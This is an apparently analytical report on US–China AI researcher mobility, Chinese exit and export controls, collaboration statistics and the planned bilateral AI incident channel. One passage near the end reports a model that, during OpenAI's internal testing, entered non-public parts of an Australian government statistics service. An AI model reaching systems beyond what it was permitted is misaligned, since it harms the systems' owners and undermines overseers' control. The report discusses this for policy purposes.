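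Not everyone was reassured. In ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), Beijing resident Miles Zheng described social media full of warnings about 15 September. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) cites two academics in Singapore. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, said outsiders would learn how China applied its "wide remit" only from actual cases, and Dylan Loh thought the rules would "send a message" about leaks. Such a message can change behaviour even without a ban, because researchers who are unsure whether a talk would break the rules can decline the invitation.

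The regulation does not explain the approval practice that Bloomberg reported two months before the regulation was published. Song and Guan find no new general system of exit approval in it, and they write that a person's occupation or employer alone is not a ground for a ban under Article 4. The article therefore does not cover a DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule, or the engineer's spouse. If officials do require such people to get approval, they must be relying on the 2013 law, unpublished instructions or pressure through employers. An engineer who is refused informally may have no written decision to challenge.

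In June 2026 China promised in a human rights plan to "prevent and rectify" unlawful travel restrictions on relatives of people involved in crimes, according to Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026). The AI specialists in Bloomberg's report are not accused of crimes, so this promise does not clearly protect their families.

The regulation also affects visitors. Immigration authorities can impose an entry ban of one to five years on foreigners who give false information in a visa application or on arrival. Organisations are responsible for the accuracy of the invitations they send, so the host of a scientific meeting should describe the purpose of the visit truthfully. Chong also raised the case of Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in June 2026. China says he is suspected of breaking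 its laws, while the United States says China is holding him improperly. The case has no reported connection to AI, but it may make some Americans more reluctant to travel to China.

### The Manus case and Beijing's reasons

Manus, a company founded in China, became famous in early 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, reports that Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks.

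In March 2026 news organisations reported that China had barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country. Bloomberg, citing the Financial Times, later reported that two founders were affected. In April China's foreign-investment review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and would operate independently again.

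The case shows why Beijing sees the movement of people as a way for technology to leave the country. A group of engineers who know how to build a system can rebuild much of it elsewhere, even without taking any files. Moving a company's registration abroad can also make it easier for a foreign buyer to acquire its team. 荣 reports that a research institute at Fudan University criticised companies that develop technology in China, move abroad and then sell themselves to foreigners. American officials have similar worries about scientists who take knowledge to China.

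However, the Manus case cannot explain the whole policy. The warning against travelling to the United States came months before Meta's offer, and Bloomberg's sources said the restrictions on AI staff were not necessarily linked to the case and described preventing leaks as a broader goal. Beijing was limiting foreign investment at the same time. The Next Web reported that in late April 2026 officials told companies including Moonshot AI and ByteDance to refuse American investment unless they had prior clearance.

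Travel restrictions may also drive away some of the people China wants to keep. Bloomberg suggests that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose between staying home and leaving earlier in their careers. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* warns that a researcher already working in America might also hesitate to go home, because accepting an important job in Beijing could mean losing the freedom to travel. That reluctance would particularly hurt a crisis-time network, since people who have worked in both countries are among its most useful members.

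### Sending staff and technology abroad

The State Council's outbound investment regulation, Order No. 837, took effect on 1 July 2026 and addresses one way a company like Manus can move a team abroad. It restricts companies from sending technical staff overseas, organising people to work there, or providing technical guidance and training when these activities involve technology that China bans from export. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), also at Han Kun, describe the order as the first regulation at this level to set out systematic duties and liabilities for Chinese companies investing abroad.

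The order governs investment, so it does not obviously apply to a professor who gives a lecture in London. It could apply if a Chinese developer sent engineers to set up a laboratory in Singapore and train local staff to test dangerous AI systems. The legality of that work would depend largely on whether what the engineers taught was on China's list of controlled technologies.

China has included AI on that list since August 2020, when the commerce ministry added technology for interacting with AI systems and for recommending content to individual users. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* notes that the change came three weeks after an executive order by President Trump. By July 2026 regulators were discussing broader limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Trivium China's *China is still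 mulling model controls* (2026).

The commerce and science ministries published a draft on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to the list, banning the export of 14 and restricting 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country.

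Under the draft, the core technology of a large AI model would be restricted if the model was trained with at least 10^26 calculations, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. The 10^26 threshold matches the one in the abandoned US AI Diffusion Rule. An unrestricted model could become restricted if it rose into the top ten.

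The draft would also restrict technology that lets an AI agent break a task into at least 20 linked steps with a specified level of accuracy, or lets at least 60 agents work together efficiently. It would restrict technology that uses AI to find weaknesses in software. It would ban the export of models trained on China's core data and of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code.

The restriction on finding software weaknesses matters for AI safety contacts because engineers in both countries need to measure how well new models can break into computer systems. The tools they use for this may themselves be able to find weaknesses. A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to lend such a tool to an American laboratory, even if both sides intended to use it only for testing.

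The draft would leave other forms of exchange open. It exempts technology that developers have already released as open source or described in academic papers. It also does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface. An American safety researcher could therefore keep testing a Chinese model over the internet, or download and examine one whose weights are public.

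Rong explains how the exemption would work for existing models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the threshold, but it ranks in the top ten. The new rules would have little practical effect on it because DeepSeek has published its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than two trillion parameters and remains closed, so the exemption does not apply. The draft would restrict licensing such technology abroad, transferring its ownership, or installing an unpublished restricted model on foreign computers.

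Companies had to respond before the draft became final. Until the new rules take effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, 荣 reports. Registration could slow an exchange even if the ministry raises no objection.

Like American export law, the draft makes it easier to publish the details of a dangerous fault than to share them privately. It covers technology, so it would probably not apply to a short warning from Beijing that omits the technical details. But the American engineers who received such a warning could not check it and would have to decide how seriously to take it.

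### Easier entry for foreign scientists

China has made it easier for foreign scientists to come, while making it harder for some of its own specialists to leave. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The Quincy Institute describes a wider policy of building laboratories with other countries and hosting international organisations, including the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026.

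The Quincy Institute argues that China is widening its scientific contacts while the United States narrows its own. This fairly describes China's policy towards foreign institutions, but it fits the reported restrictions on AI engineers poorly. Beijing seems willing to expand exchange when it can choose the partners and the setting, but more cautious when its leading specialists go abroad. The institute also notes that political controls and data rules make some foreigners hesitate to build careers in China or keep sensitive data there.

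The travel controls give organisers of AI safety meetings a reason to hold them in China. An engineer who cannot get approval for a trip to Boston could still talk to an American colleague in Shanghai, though Chinese data and secrecy laws would apply there too.

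## What happened to collaboration and researcher migration after 2018

Americans and Chinese have done less technical research together since 2019, and many scientists of Chinese origin in the United States say they are afraid to take part in it. It is less clear how much of this the restrictions caused, because the pandemic closed borders soon after the restrictions began, and China was becoming a much better place to do science. AI also differs from science as a whole, because most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 have stayed there.

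### Fewer joint papers

Joint US–Chinese research on advanced technology grew for decades and peaked in 2019, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, based the analysis on more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies. In 2016, nearly half of China's international research collaborations involved American scientists. In the latest data, that share had fallen to slightly more than a quarter, though the United States was still China's largest partner.

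The share could have fallen even if Chinese scientists had kept every American partner, if they also added new ones in Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, where ASPI found rapid growth. ASPI also calculates a "collaboration intensity", which divides joint work by an average of the two countries' total output. This measure is drifting back to its 2005 level, but it would have fallen even if the same Americans and Chinese had kept writing the same number of papers together, because China's share of world research in these fields rose from 13% to nearly 40% over the period. The fall in the volume of joint work after 2019 is more worrying, because the number of working relationships matters more for a crisis-time network than their share of Chinese science.

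ASPI attributes the decline to research security policies, mainly because the two coincided. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence by showing that the average share of European co-authors on Chinese papers kept rising after 2018 while the American share dropped sharply. If Chinese scientists had simply needed foreign co-authors less, both shares should have fallen.

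### American partners compared with European ones

Aghion and colleagues used the same contrast to estimate how the restrictions affected individual scientists in China. They compared 23,662 researchers who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012 and had no European ones with 17,858 who had relied heavily on Europeans and had no American ones. The two groups had published at similar rates before 2018, and the economists followed both until 2021. The group with European co-authors indicates what would have happened to the other group without the restrictions. For example, if yearly citations rose by 20 for researchers with European co-authors and by 16 for those with American co-authors, the estimated effect would be a loss of four citations a year.

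Each researcher's papers from a given year received an estimated loss of about four citations, or 6% of the earlier average. Publications in the most-cited 5% of journals fell by about 9%, while the total number of papers fell by only about 1%, a statistically weak result. Most of these researchers found new co-authors outside the United States, but the new co-authors had weaker citation records than the Americans they replaced. The most-cited third of researchers were affected most.

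The results on co-authors bear more directly on personal ties. The chance that one of these researchers would publish with a new or recent American co-author in a given year fell by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 24.5%. The chance of publishing with an American they had worked with for more than five years rose by 1.5 points. Long-standing partnerships survived while fewer new ones formed, as one would expect if the network of contacts available in a crisis were going to shrink slowly.

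The study has several weaknesses. It treats everything Washington did in 2018 as a single event, so the China Initiative's share of the 6% is unknown. The two groups followed similar paths before 2018 only after adjusting for factors such as field and seniority. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that a study by Li and Wang with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect. Their own sample leaves out scientists who began publishing after 2012, who are the most likely to need new foreign contacts. It also leaves out those with partners in both regions, who tended to be more productive.

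The comparison with Europe only partly controls for the pandemic. Border closures interrupted European partnerships too, so their effect cancels out if they damaged American and European partnerships equally. But the comparison would overstate the effect of the 2018 rules if working with Americans became harder during the pandemic for unrelated reasons.

On the American side, Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues studied the life sciences during the NIH investigations. Mazzocco and Mei (2022) describe their work in *How U.S.-China Tensions Have Hurt American Science*. The team compared 32,056 lead researchers who had worked with Chinese partners between 2010 and 2014 with 70,746 who had worked with partners in other countries. After 2018, the first group's output in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, fell by just under 2% relative to the second group's, and citations to it fell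 by about 7%.

Citations to researchers with Chinese partners were already down 9% in 2019, before the pandemic could have affected their work. The decline reached 18% in 2020, and the pandemic may have contributed to the further drop. The decline was also greater in fields that depended more on NIH money, which suggests that the investigations were at least partly responsible.

Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists in the United States, most of whom had become unwilling to deal with Chinese institutions. One described university administrators who did not process requests to travel to China. Another had turned down every Chinese invitation to collaborate or give a talk. Bibliometric studies miss such decisions because a declined invitation produces no paper. But 12 interviews are too few to establish how common these decisions are, and the findings may not apply to AI researchers,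 who rarely depend on the NIH.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese origin

To measure the chilling effect directly, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities, most of them professors, between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 65% were worried about collaborating with China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of that 45% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form.

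These numbers probably overstate scientists' fear. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that scientists founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, distributed the questionnaire through its members and 11 Chinese-American professional associations. Scientists who felt threatened had more reason to answer, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues warn that both biases exaggerate the harm. Engineers and computer scientists, who were more fearful than the mathematicians and physical scientists, made up 35% of the respondents but only 18% of a comparable group in a government survey.

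Xie and colleagues write that 72% of respondents did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, but their supplementary tables show that this figure combines the 51% who felt unsafe with the 21% who were unsure. Of the respondents who did not feel safe, 67% cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers, and nearly as many, 65%, cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which had increased during the pandemic.

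Two other surveys from 2021 found similar levels of anxiety. In one, 295 members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities replied, and 59% of them did not feel safe. In the other, the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100 surveyed scientists at 83 universities, and about half of those of Chinese origin feared surveillance by the US government. This second survey had the broadest design because it also included scientists without Chinese names, but fewer than 7% of those invited took part.

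Xie and colleagues also asked whether universities encouraged collaboration with China, and the answers suggest that official attitudes changed quickly. Of the respondents who answered, 80% thought their university had encouraged it before 2018, but only 3.4% thought it still did. The 80% figure depends on memory, and nearly a third of the sample skipped each question, but the five-university survey found a similar fall, from 77% to 9%.

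In the Arizona survey, cited by Aghion and colleagues, 16% of the scientists who had recently done research involving China said they had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason was that they wanted to keep their distance because of the China Initiative. This is probably the closest anyone has come to counting broken ties. About five in six of these scientists had not ended or suspended a collaboration in this way, even at the height of the prosecutions.

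### How Americans judge a Chinese partner

By 2026 caution about China extended well beyond scientists who feared prosecution. Alexander Furnas, Ruixue Jia and colleagues showed 7,154 scientists in the United States a hypothetical proposal for National Science Foundation funding, according to Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*. The proposal was unclassified and had already passed peer review. The researchers randomly assigned scientists to read a version with a partner in Germany or an otherwise identical version with a partner in China, so only the partner's country can explain a systematic difference in the answers.

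| Response to the proposal | Scientists: Germany | Scientists: China | Policy community: Germany | Policy community: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would fund it without conditions | 48% | 30% | 68% | 28% |
| Would reject it | 1.9% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 12.6% |

The policy community here means 1,249 officials, former officials, think-tank analysts and scholars of international relations. Most of the scientists who read the Chinese version chose to fund it with conditions. They usually required that the partner have no military affiliation or that the work have no use in surveillance. A joint project on AI safety could often meet such conditions, though a Chinese university that also does defence work would have difficulty meeting the one on military affiliation.

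The gap appeared even among Asian American scientists and scientists who had worked with Chinese partners. Past collaboration with China does not seem to make people willing to fund such work without safeguards. It may still make them more willing to answer a call from someone they know, but the experiment did not test this.

The gap that Furnas and colleagues call a penalty could reflect prejudice, or a reasonable judgement that working with a strategic rival carries more risk than working with an ally. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. There is also no equivalent experiment from before 2018, so the results cannot show that attitudes have changed. The proposals concerned batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science. Only about 3% of the scientists in the original random sample took part.

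### Scientists who returned to China

Many more scientists thought about leaving than left. Xie and colleagues used a database of scientific papers to estimate departures, counting authors with common Chinese surnames who had first published from an American institution and later from a Chinese one without any American affiliation. The table gives their counts for every third year, and each total is the sum of the four groups of fields they report.

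| Year | Engineering and computer science | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85 | 490 |
| 2015 | 110 | 715 |
| 2018 | 196 | 1,062 |
| 2021 | 298 | 1,490 |

The yearly number of scientists returning to China rose by 428 between 2018 and 2021, compared with 347 in the three years before. Xie and colleagues conclude that return migration accelerated after the China Initiative began, but percentage growth slowed slightly, from 49% to 40%. In engineering and computer science, the fields closest to AI, it slowed from 78% to 52%. Scientists were already returning in growing numbers because China offered them money, status and good laboratories. The restrictions may have led more to return, but the counts do not show a clear break in 2018.

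The method can also overcount departures. A professor who held posts in both countries and gave up the American one would count as having left, even without moving, and such dual posts became risky after 2018. The method also undercounts, because it misses people who joined a Chinese company and stopped publishing. Even with a generous allowance for these errors, returnees were a very small part of the Chinese-origin scientific workforce in the United States.

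Xie and colleagues give Song-Chun Zhu as their example from AI. Zhu, a computer scientist who directed a centre for vision, learning and autonomy at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he intended to return to China, where he became dean of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University. After his announcement, a pseudonymous article thanking Donald Trump for sending such people home spread on Chinese social media. The article is poor evidence of Zhu's motives, since its writer had an obvious interest in presenting the move as an American mistake.

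A move like Zhu's may not damage the network of contacts that the two countries could use in a crisis. Someone who has run a laboratory in Los Angeles still knows American colleagues after moving to Beijing, and a dean there may have better access to Chinese officials than a professor in California. The United States loses a researcher, but the move may still improve contact between the two countries, provided both governments let that person keep talking to Americans.

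### Joint papers on AI safety

There is little direct evidence on AI safety research. Bucknall and colleagues report that China remained the leading foreign partner on American AI safety papers after the restrictions of 2018. However, China could have stayed first even if the number of joint papers fell, as long as no other country overtook it. A paper with co-authors in several countries also counts once for each country.

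Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their figures end before the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List and before the National Science Foundation banned projects with listed institutions. The figures show that American and Chinese researchers were still coauthoring work on AI safety several years into the China Initiative. It is unknown whether they still do so as often.

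### Chinese AI researchers at American institutions

One study sampled researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019. In that sample, 100 people had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution in 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

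The figure of 87 out of 100 is close to the long-term rate at which Chinese doctoral graduates have stayed in the United States, so there is no sign of an exodus from this group. The sample is small, but ordinary sampling error would still leave the true figure at roughly 80% or more. Sheehan and Zhuang classify employers and universities by where they are headquartered, so someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could count as working for an American institution. The figure may therefore slightly overstate how many of these people live in the United States.

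Those who did leave were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, wrote widely cited papers with leading AI researchers during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A few such people could give American researchers a way to reach the heads of Chinese frontier developers, though Chinese officials reportedly require founders, among others, to get approval before leaving the country.

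The evidence from university departments is less certain. Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, profiled 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 American universities. About half had joined an American faculty since 2018, and Wang infers that tensions with China drove out many of their older colleagues. But the study looked at faculty only at one point in 2024, so it did not observe anyone leaving. Growth alone could produce the same result, since a group that grew by 10% a year and lost nobody would double in about seven years, and half its members would then be recent arrivals.

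Wang's data show that American universities kept hiring these scientists, especially in AI. Nearly half of those appointed for 2024 worked in AI. Nine in ten of the professors had American doctorates, and most had earned their first degree in mainland China.

### Where elite AI researchers work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, is a much larger count. It classifies researchers by where they took their first degree, a rough guide to where they grew up. The table compares researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2025 with those who had papers there in 2022.

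| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of the Chinese-trained who work in China | 57% | 69% |

China has overtaken the United States as the main workplace of these researchers. Most of the change comes from people who never left China, rather than from researchers leaving the United States. China trains far more AI researchers than it did, and more of them stay. Among authors who work in the United States, the share whose first degree is from China rose by four percentage points.

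Combining these shares suggests that about 20% of all authors in 2022, and about 18% in 2025, had trained in China and worked outside it. The conference grew from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to 5,823 in 2025, so the number of Chinese-trained researchers abroad almost certainly rose even as their share fell. A network of contacts for use in a crisis can therefore draw on more people abroad than before.

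The count covers only one conference and misses engineers at frontier developers who do not publish. The 2025 edition is based on about 40% of the authors, while the previous one used a much smaller random sample. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the new data come from career histories that researchers enter on the website where they submit papers. Those who complete their histories may differ from those who do not. Sheehan and Zhuang also give slightly different figures for 2022, with 42% of the researchers at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. These limitations are unlikely to reverse a shift of this size.

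### What the 30-to-1 ratio counts

In October 2026 the New York Times reported, in an article reprinted by The Straits Times, that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite journey. The IANS wire story *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described this as one researcher moving to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America. Readers could easily take such sentences as a count of people who moved during the year.

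Ma and Yang found 30 authors with a Chinese first degree working in the United States for every one with an American first degree working in China. They counted where people were in 2025, regardless of when they had moved, so someone who left Beijing for California in 2005 would still be among the 30. The one researcher in China may not be American, because a student from Chengdu who took a bachelor's degree in Michigan and then went home would count as American-trained.

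Much of the imbalance reflects the size of the two groups. Of the authors, 57% earned their first degree at a Chinese university and 13% at an American one. If both groups had been equally likely to move to the other country, the ratio would still have been more than four to one. Even after adjusting for group size, a Chinese-trained researcher was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-trained one was to work in China.

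The ratio has become less lopsided since 2022, when it was 46 to one, but it still shows that the network relies mostly on Chinese-trained people in America. The migration counts record only where these people work, so they don't show whether they have become afraid to contact colleagues in China.

### Why more Chinese researchers stay in China

Ma and Yang give two explanations for the growing share of Chinese-trained researchers who work at home: plentiful jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. Their count cannot show how much each contributed. Some separate evidence supports the visa explanation. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Flynn and others, which found that the China Initiative had reduced the enrolment of Chinese students in American doctoral programmes.

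The share of Chinese-trained authors working anywhere outside China fell from 43% to 31% in three years, which suggests that opportunities at home mattered a great deal. If American policy were the whole explanation, many of the students it deterred should have gone to Britain, Canada or Singapore. Sheehan told KrASIA that "there were very few opportunities" to work at the forefront of AI in China five or ten years ago, and that by 2025 there were many. Chinese companies such as Ant Group and Kuaishou had recruiting booths at NeurIPS, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a prominent OpenAI researcher.

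The pandemic probably also had a delayed effect. Many of the doctoral students who published at NeurIPS in 2025 would have chosen their universities between 2020 and 2022, when travel between the two countries was extremely difficult. Some may have stayed in China for that reason alone. If so, part of the rise could reverse as later students replace them. However, Sheehan and Zhuang note that daily flights between the countries were still below 30% of their earlier level in late 2025.

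Policy developments since the 2025 count could also push the numbers further in the same direction. China has reportedly extended its exit approvals to private AI companies. The Trump administration has also proposed, as Stan mentions, charging $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main work visa for skilled foreigners.

DeepSeek illustrates how training researchers in China limits their personal ties to Americans. A Hoover Institution analysis (2026) of the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers found that more than half had never studied or held a position outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China, though a sample drawn from DeepSeek's papers would naturally include many returnees. An American engineer trying to reach the company in an emergency could look for a former classmate among them, but most of DeepSeek's researchers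 have never had American classmates.

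## Who can still take part in US–China AI safety contacts

Most of DeepSeek's researchers have no American classmates, so an American engineer trying to reach the company in an emergency would probably have to go through someone who attends US–China meetings. Unofficial meetings have continued since 2023, and the two governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026. At the unofficial meetings whose participants are known, most of the Chinese participants are professors and policy specialists, and engineers from China's frontier developers rarely attend.

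### Scientists and companies, 2023 to 2025

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Participants met again in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. None of the meetings took place in the United States, so no Chinese participant needed an American visa. Participants living in China also didn't need permission to go abroad for the Beijing and Shanghai meetings.

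The best-known participants are hard to deter. A Turing Award winner can accept an invitation to Shanghai that a young professor waiting for a grant decision might refuse. But Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have both won the award, are in their late seventies, and their successors would come from a generation that has formed fewer new US–China partnerships, if the co-authorship figures are a guide. Hinton also left Google in 2023, so he could explain how an AI system might fail but probably not what had gone wrong in a particular company's unreleased model.

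The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023, in a separate series of talks. It said the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. Chinese companies therefore seem to have sent few people to such meetings even before Beijing tightened its travel controls on their staff, though those controls may keep Chinese engineers away now.

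### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two of the American participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI and national security, describe the talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Both used to work in government. Edelman says the talks take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", because each government fears that AI could draw them into a war neither wants.

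That complicates the idea that people need to trust each other before they can talk in a crisis. But Edelman is describing governments, and two people can learn to rely on each other while their governments remain suspicious. After seven years of meetings, the Americans must know fairly well how accurately their Chinese counterparts predict what Beijing will do. That would help them judge whether to believe a reassurance in an emergency.

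Hass says that several meetings may pass without apparent progress before the talks suddenly become more productive. A group like this needs the same people to keep coming back, which is difficult if visas or travel permits often fail to arrive. Edelman says the group explores ideas that officials have no time to develop and that governments can later disown. He does not claim that it has better access than official talks.

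In summer 2026 Edelman appeared on stage with Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, at a United Nations conference on AI and security in Geneva. Xiao was also a delegate to a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025, and in May 2026 she published advice on what the two governments should discuss. Someone with contacts in several groups can carry messages between them. But adding the groups' memberships together would count Xiao more than once, and every group would lose a participant if she could no longer travel. The Pentagon has already put her centre on its Section 1286 list.

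### The two-year gap

The governments' own talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. The White House said at the time that Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, instead credits the meeting with producing the November 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. After the Geneva meeting, the governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for about two years.

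Unofficial groups kept meeting during the gap, and one published its full list of delegates, which few such groups do. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) names 16 Chinese and 8 American participants at a four-day meeting in Beijing in October 2025, the eighth in its series. The table sorts them by the main post listed for each person.

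| Main post | Chinese delegates | American delegates |
|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 10 | 2 |
| Industry association | 3 | 1 |
| Investment fund, consultancy or other company | 3 | 4 |
| Non-profit organisation for US–China relations | 0 | 1 |
| Frontier AI developer | 0 | 0 |

Several people hold more than one post, so another reader might move one or two of them between rows, but the last row would stay the same. The list mostly gives current jobs, so it doesn't show how many delegates are former officials. At least one is, because Dennis Blair, who led the American delegation, was director of national intelligence under President Obama.

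The meeting also covered computer chips, mobile networks and trade, so its organisers had no reason to invite mostly AI safety engineers. American technology companies were represented indirectly by Naomi Wilson of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. A single participant list from 2025 also cannot show that the group is narrowing without lists from earlier rounds, or from a meeting devoted to AI safety, to compare it with.

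The delegates thought some people were missing from these contacts. They asked both governments to set up a high-level dialogue that would include "leading labs and AI safety experts" and address "loss of control", meaning AI systems that people can no longer stop or correct. They urged Washington to make it easier for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors to get conference visas. They also recommended contact points that would remain in place after a change of government. The National Committee reports that both delegations thought unofficial talks were often the only place for serious exchange on these subjects.

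### Official talks resume in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI when Trump visited China in mid-May 2026. The newsletter article quotes or summarises five Chinese experts who wrote or spoke about such talks that year: Xiao and her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. All five work on policy or diplomacy, and none works for an AI developer. Such people can still reach foreign audiences in person. Zhao called for renewed official talks at Davos in January, and Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in Munich in February.

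Cai said in May that governments should not use AI security as a reason to restrict scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. Two months later, the Pentagon added her university to the Section 1286 list.

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a state television report carried by the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, says that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first conversation during a round of trade negotiations in New York. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", which is consistent with the earlier Geneva meeting in 2024.

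Technology and foreign-policy officials ran the AI talks in 2024, and the two governments' chief trade negotiators, Bessent and He, ran them in 2026. Bessent and He have access to their presidents that scientists lack, but they also have tariffs to settle, and neither is an AI specialist. If the trade talks break down, the AI talks may stop too. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

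Neither government appears to have named any technical adviser who attended the New York talks. An AI engineer may have briefed Bessent beforehand or attended with him without the public knowing.

### Who would answer the incident channel

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the next round would take place in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would be held by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

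The two governments describe the channel differently. China's description covers "AI-related incidents", while the White House's, quoted in SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), covers "SI incidents", where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials might therefore report an accident with an ordinary chatbot that US officials consider too minor for the channel.

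The delegates in Beijing had run into a similar difficulty a year earlier. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese speaker may be talking about software attacks while an American thinks the subject is AI systems that escape control. People who have argued over such words for years will notice the confusion quickly, but a duty officer reading a translated message at night may miss it.

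Nobody outside the governments seems to know who that duty officer would be. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments must report or what they should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

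The same article describes an accident of roughly the kind the channel would have to handle. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the US government could have sent a message denying that an American agency was behind the intrusion, but Chinese officials would have needed an OpenAI engineer to explain what the model had been trying to do.

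Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has raised the same practical questions, asking which incidents the two sides must report, how fast, what information they should share and what happens if one of them stays silent. In Wallstreetcn's reprint of the post, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, someone involved in the Chinese negotiations says that time was very short in September, so the two sides put off specific problems until November.

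An official channel might make a large personal network less necessary. If each government named three engineers and cleared them in advance to speak to the other side, those six people could be more useful than hundreds of former classmates who need permission to speak. They could also talk by telephone, without visas or exit approval. But each government would have to choose engineers whom the other side was likely to believe, and the best candidates would be people the other side's experts had already met.

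### Whether the November round took place

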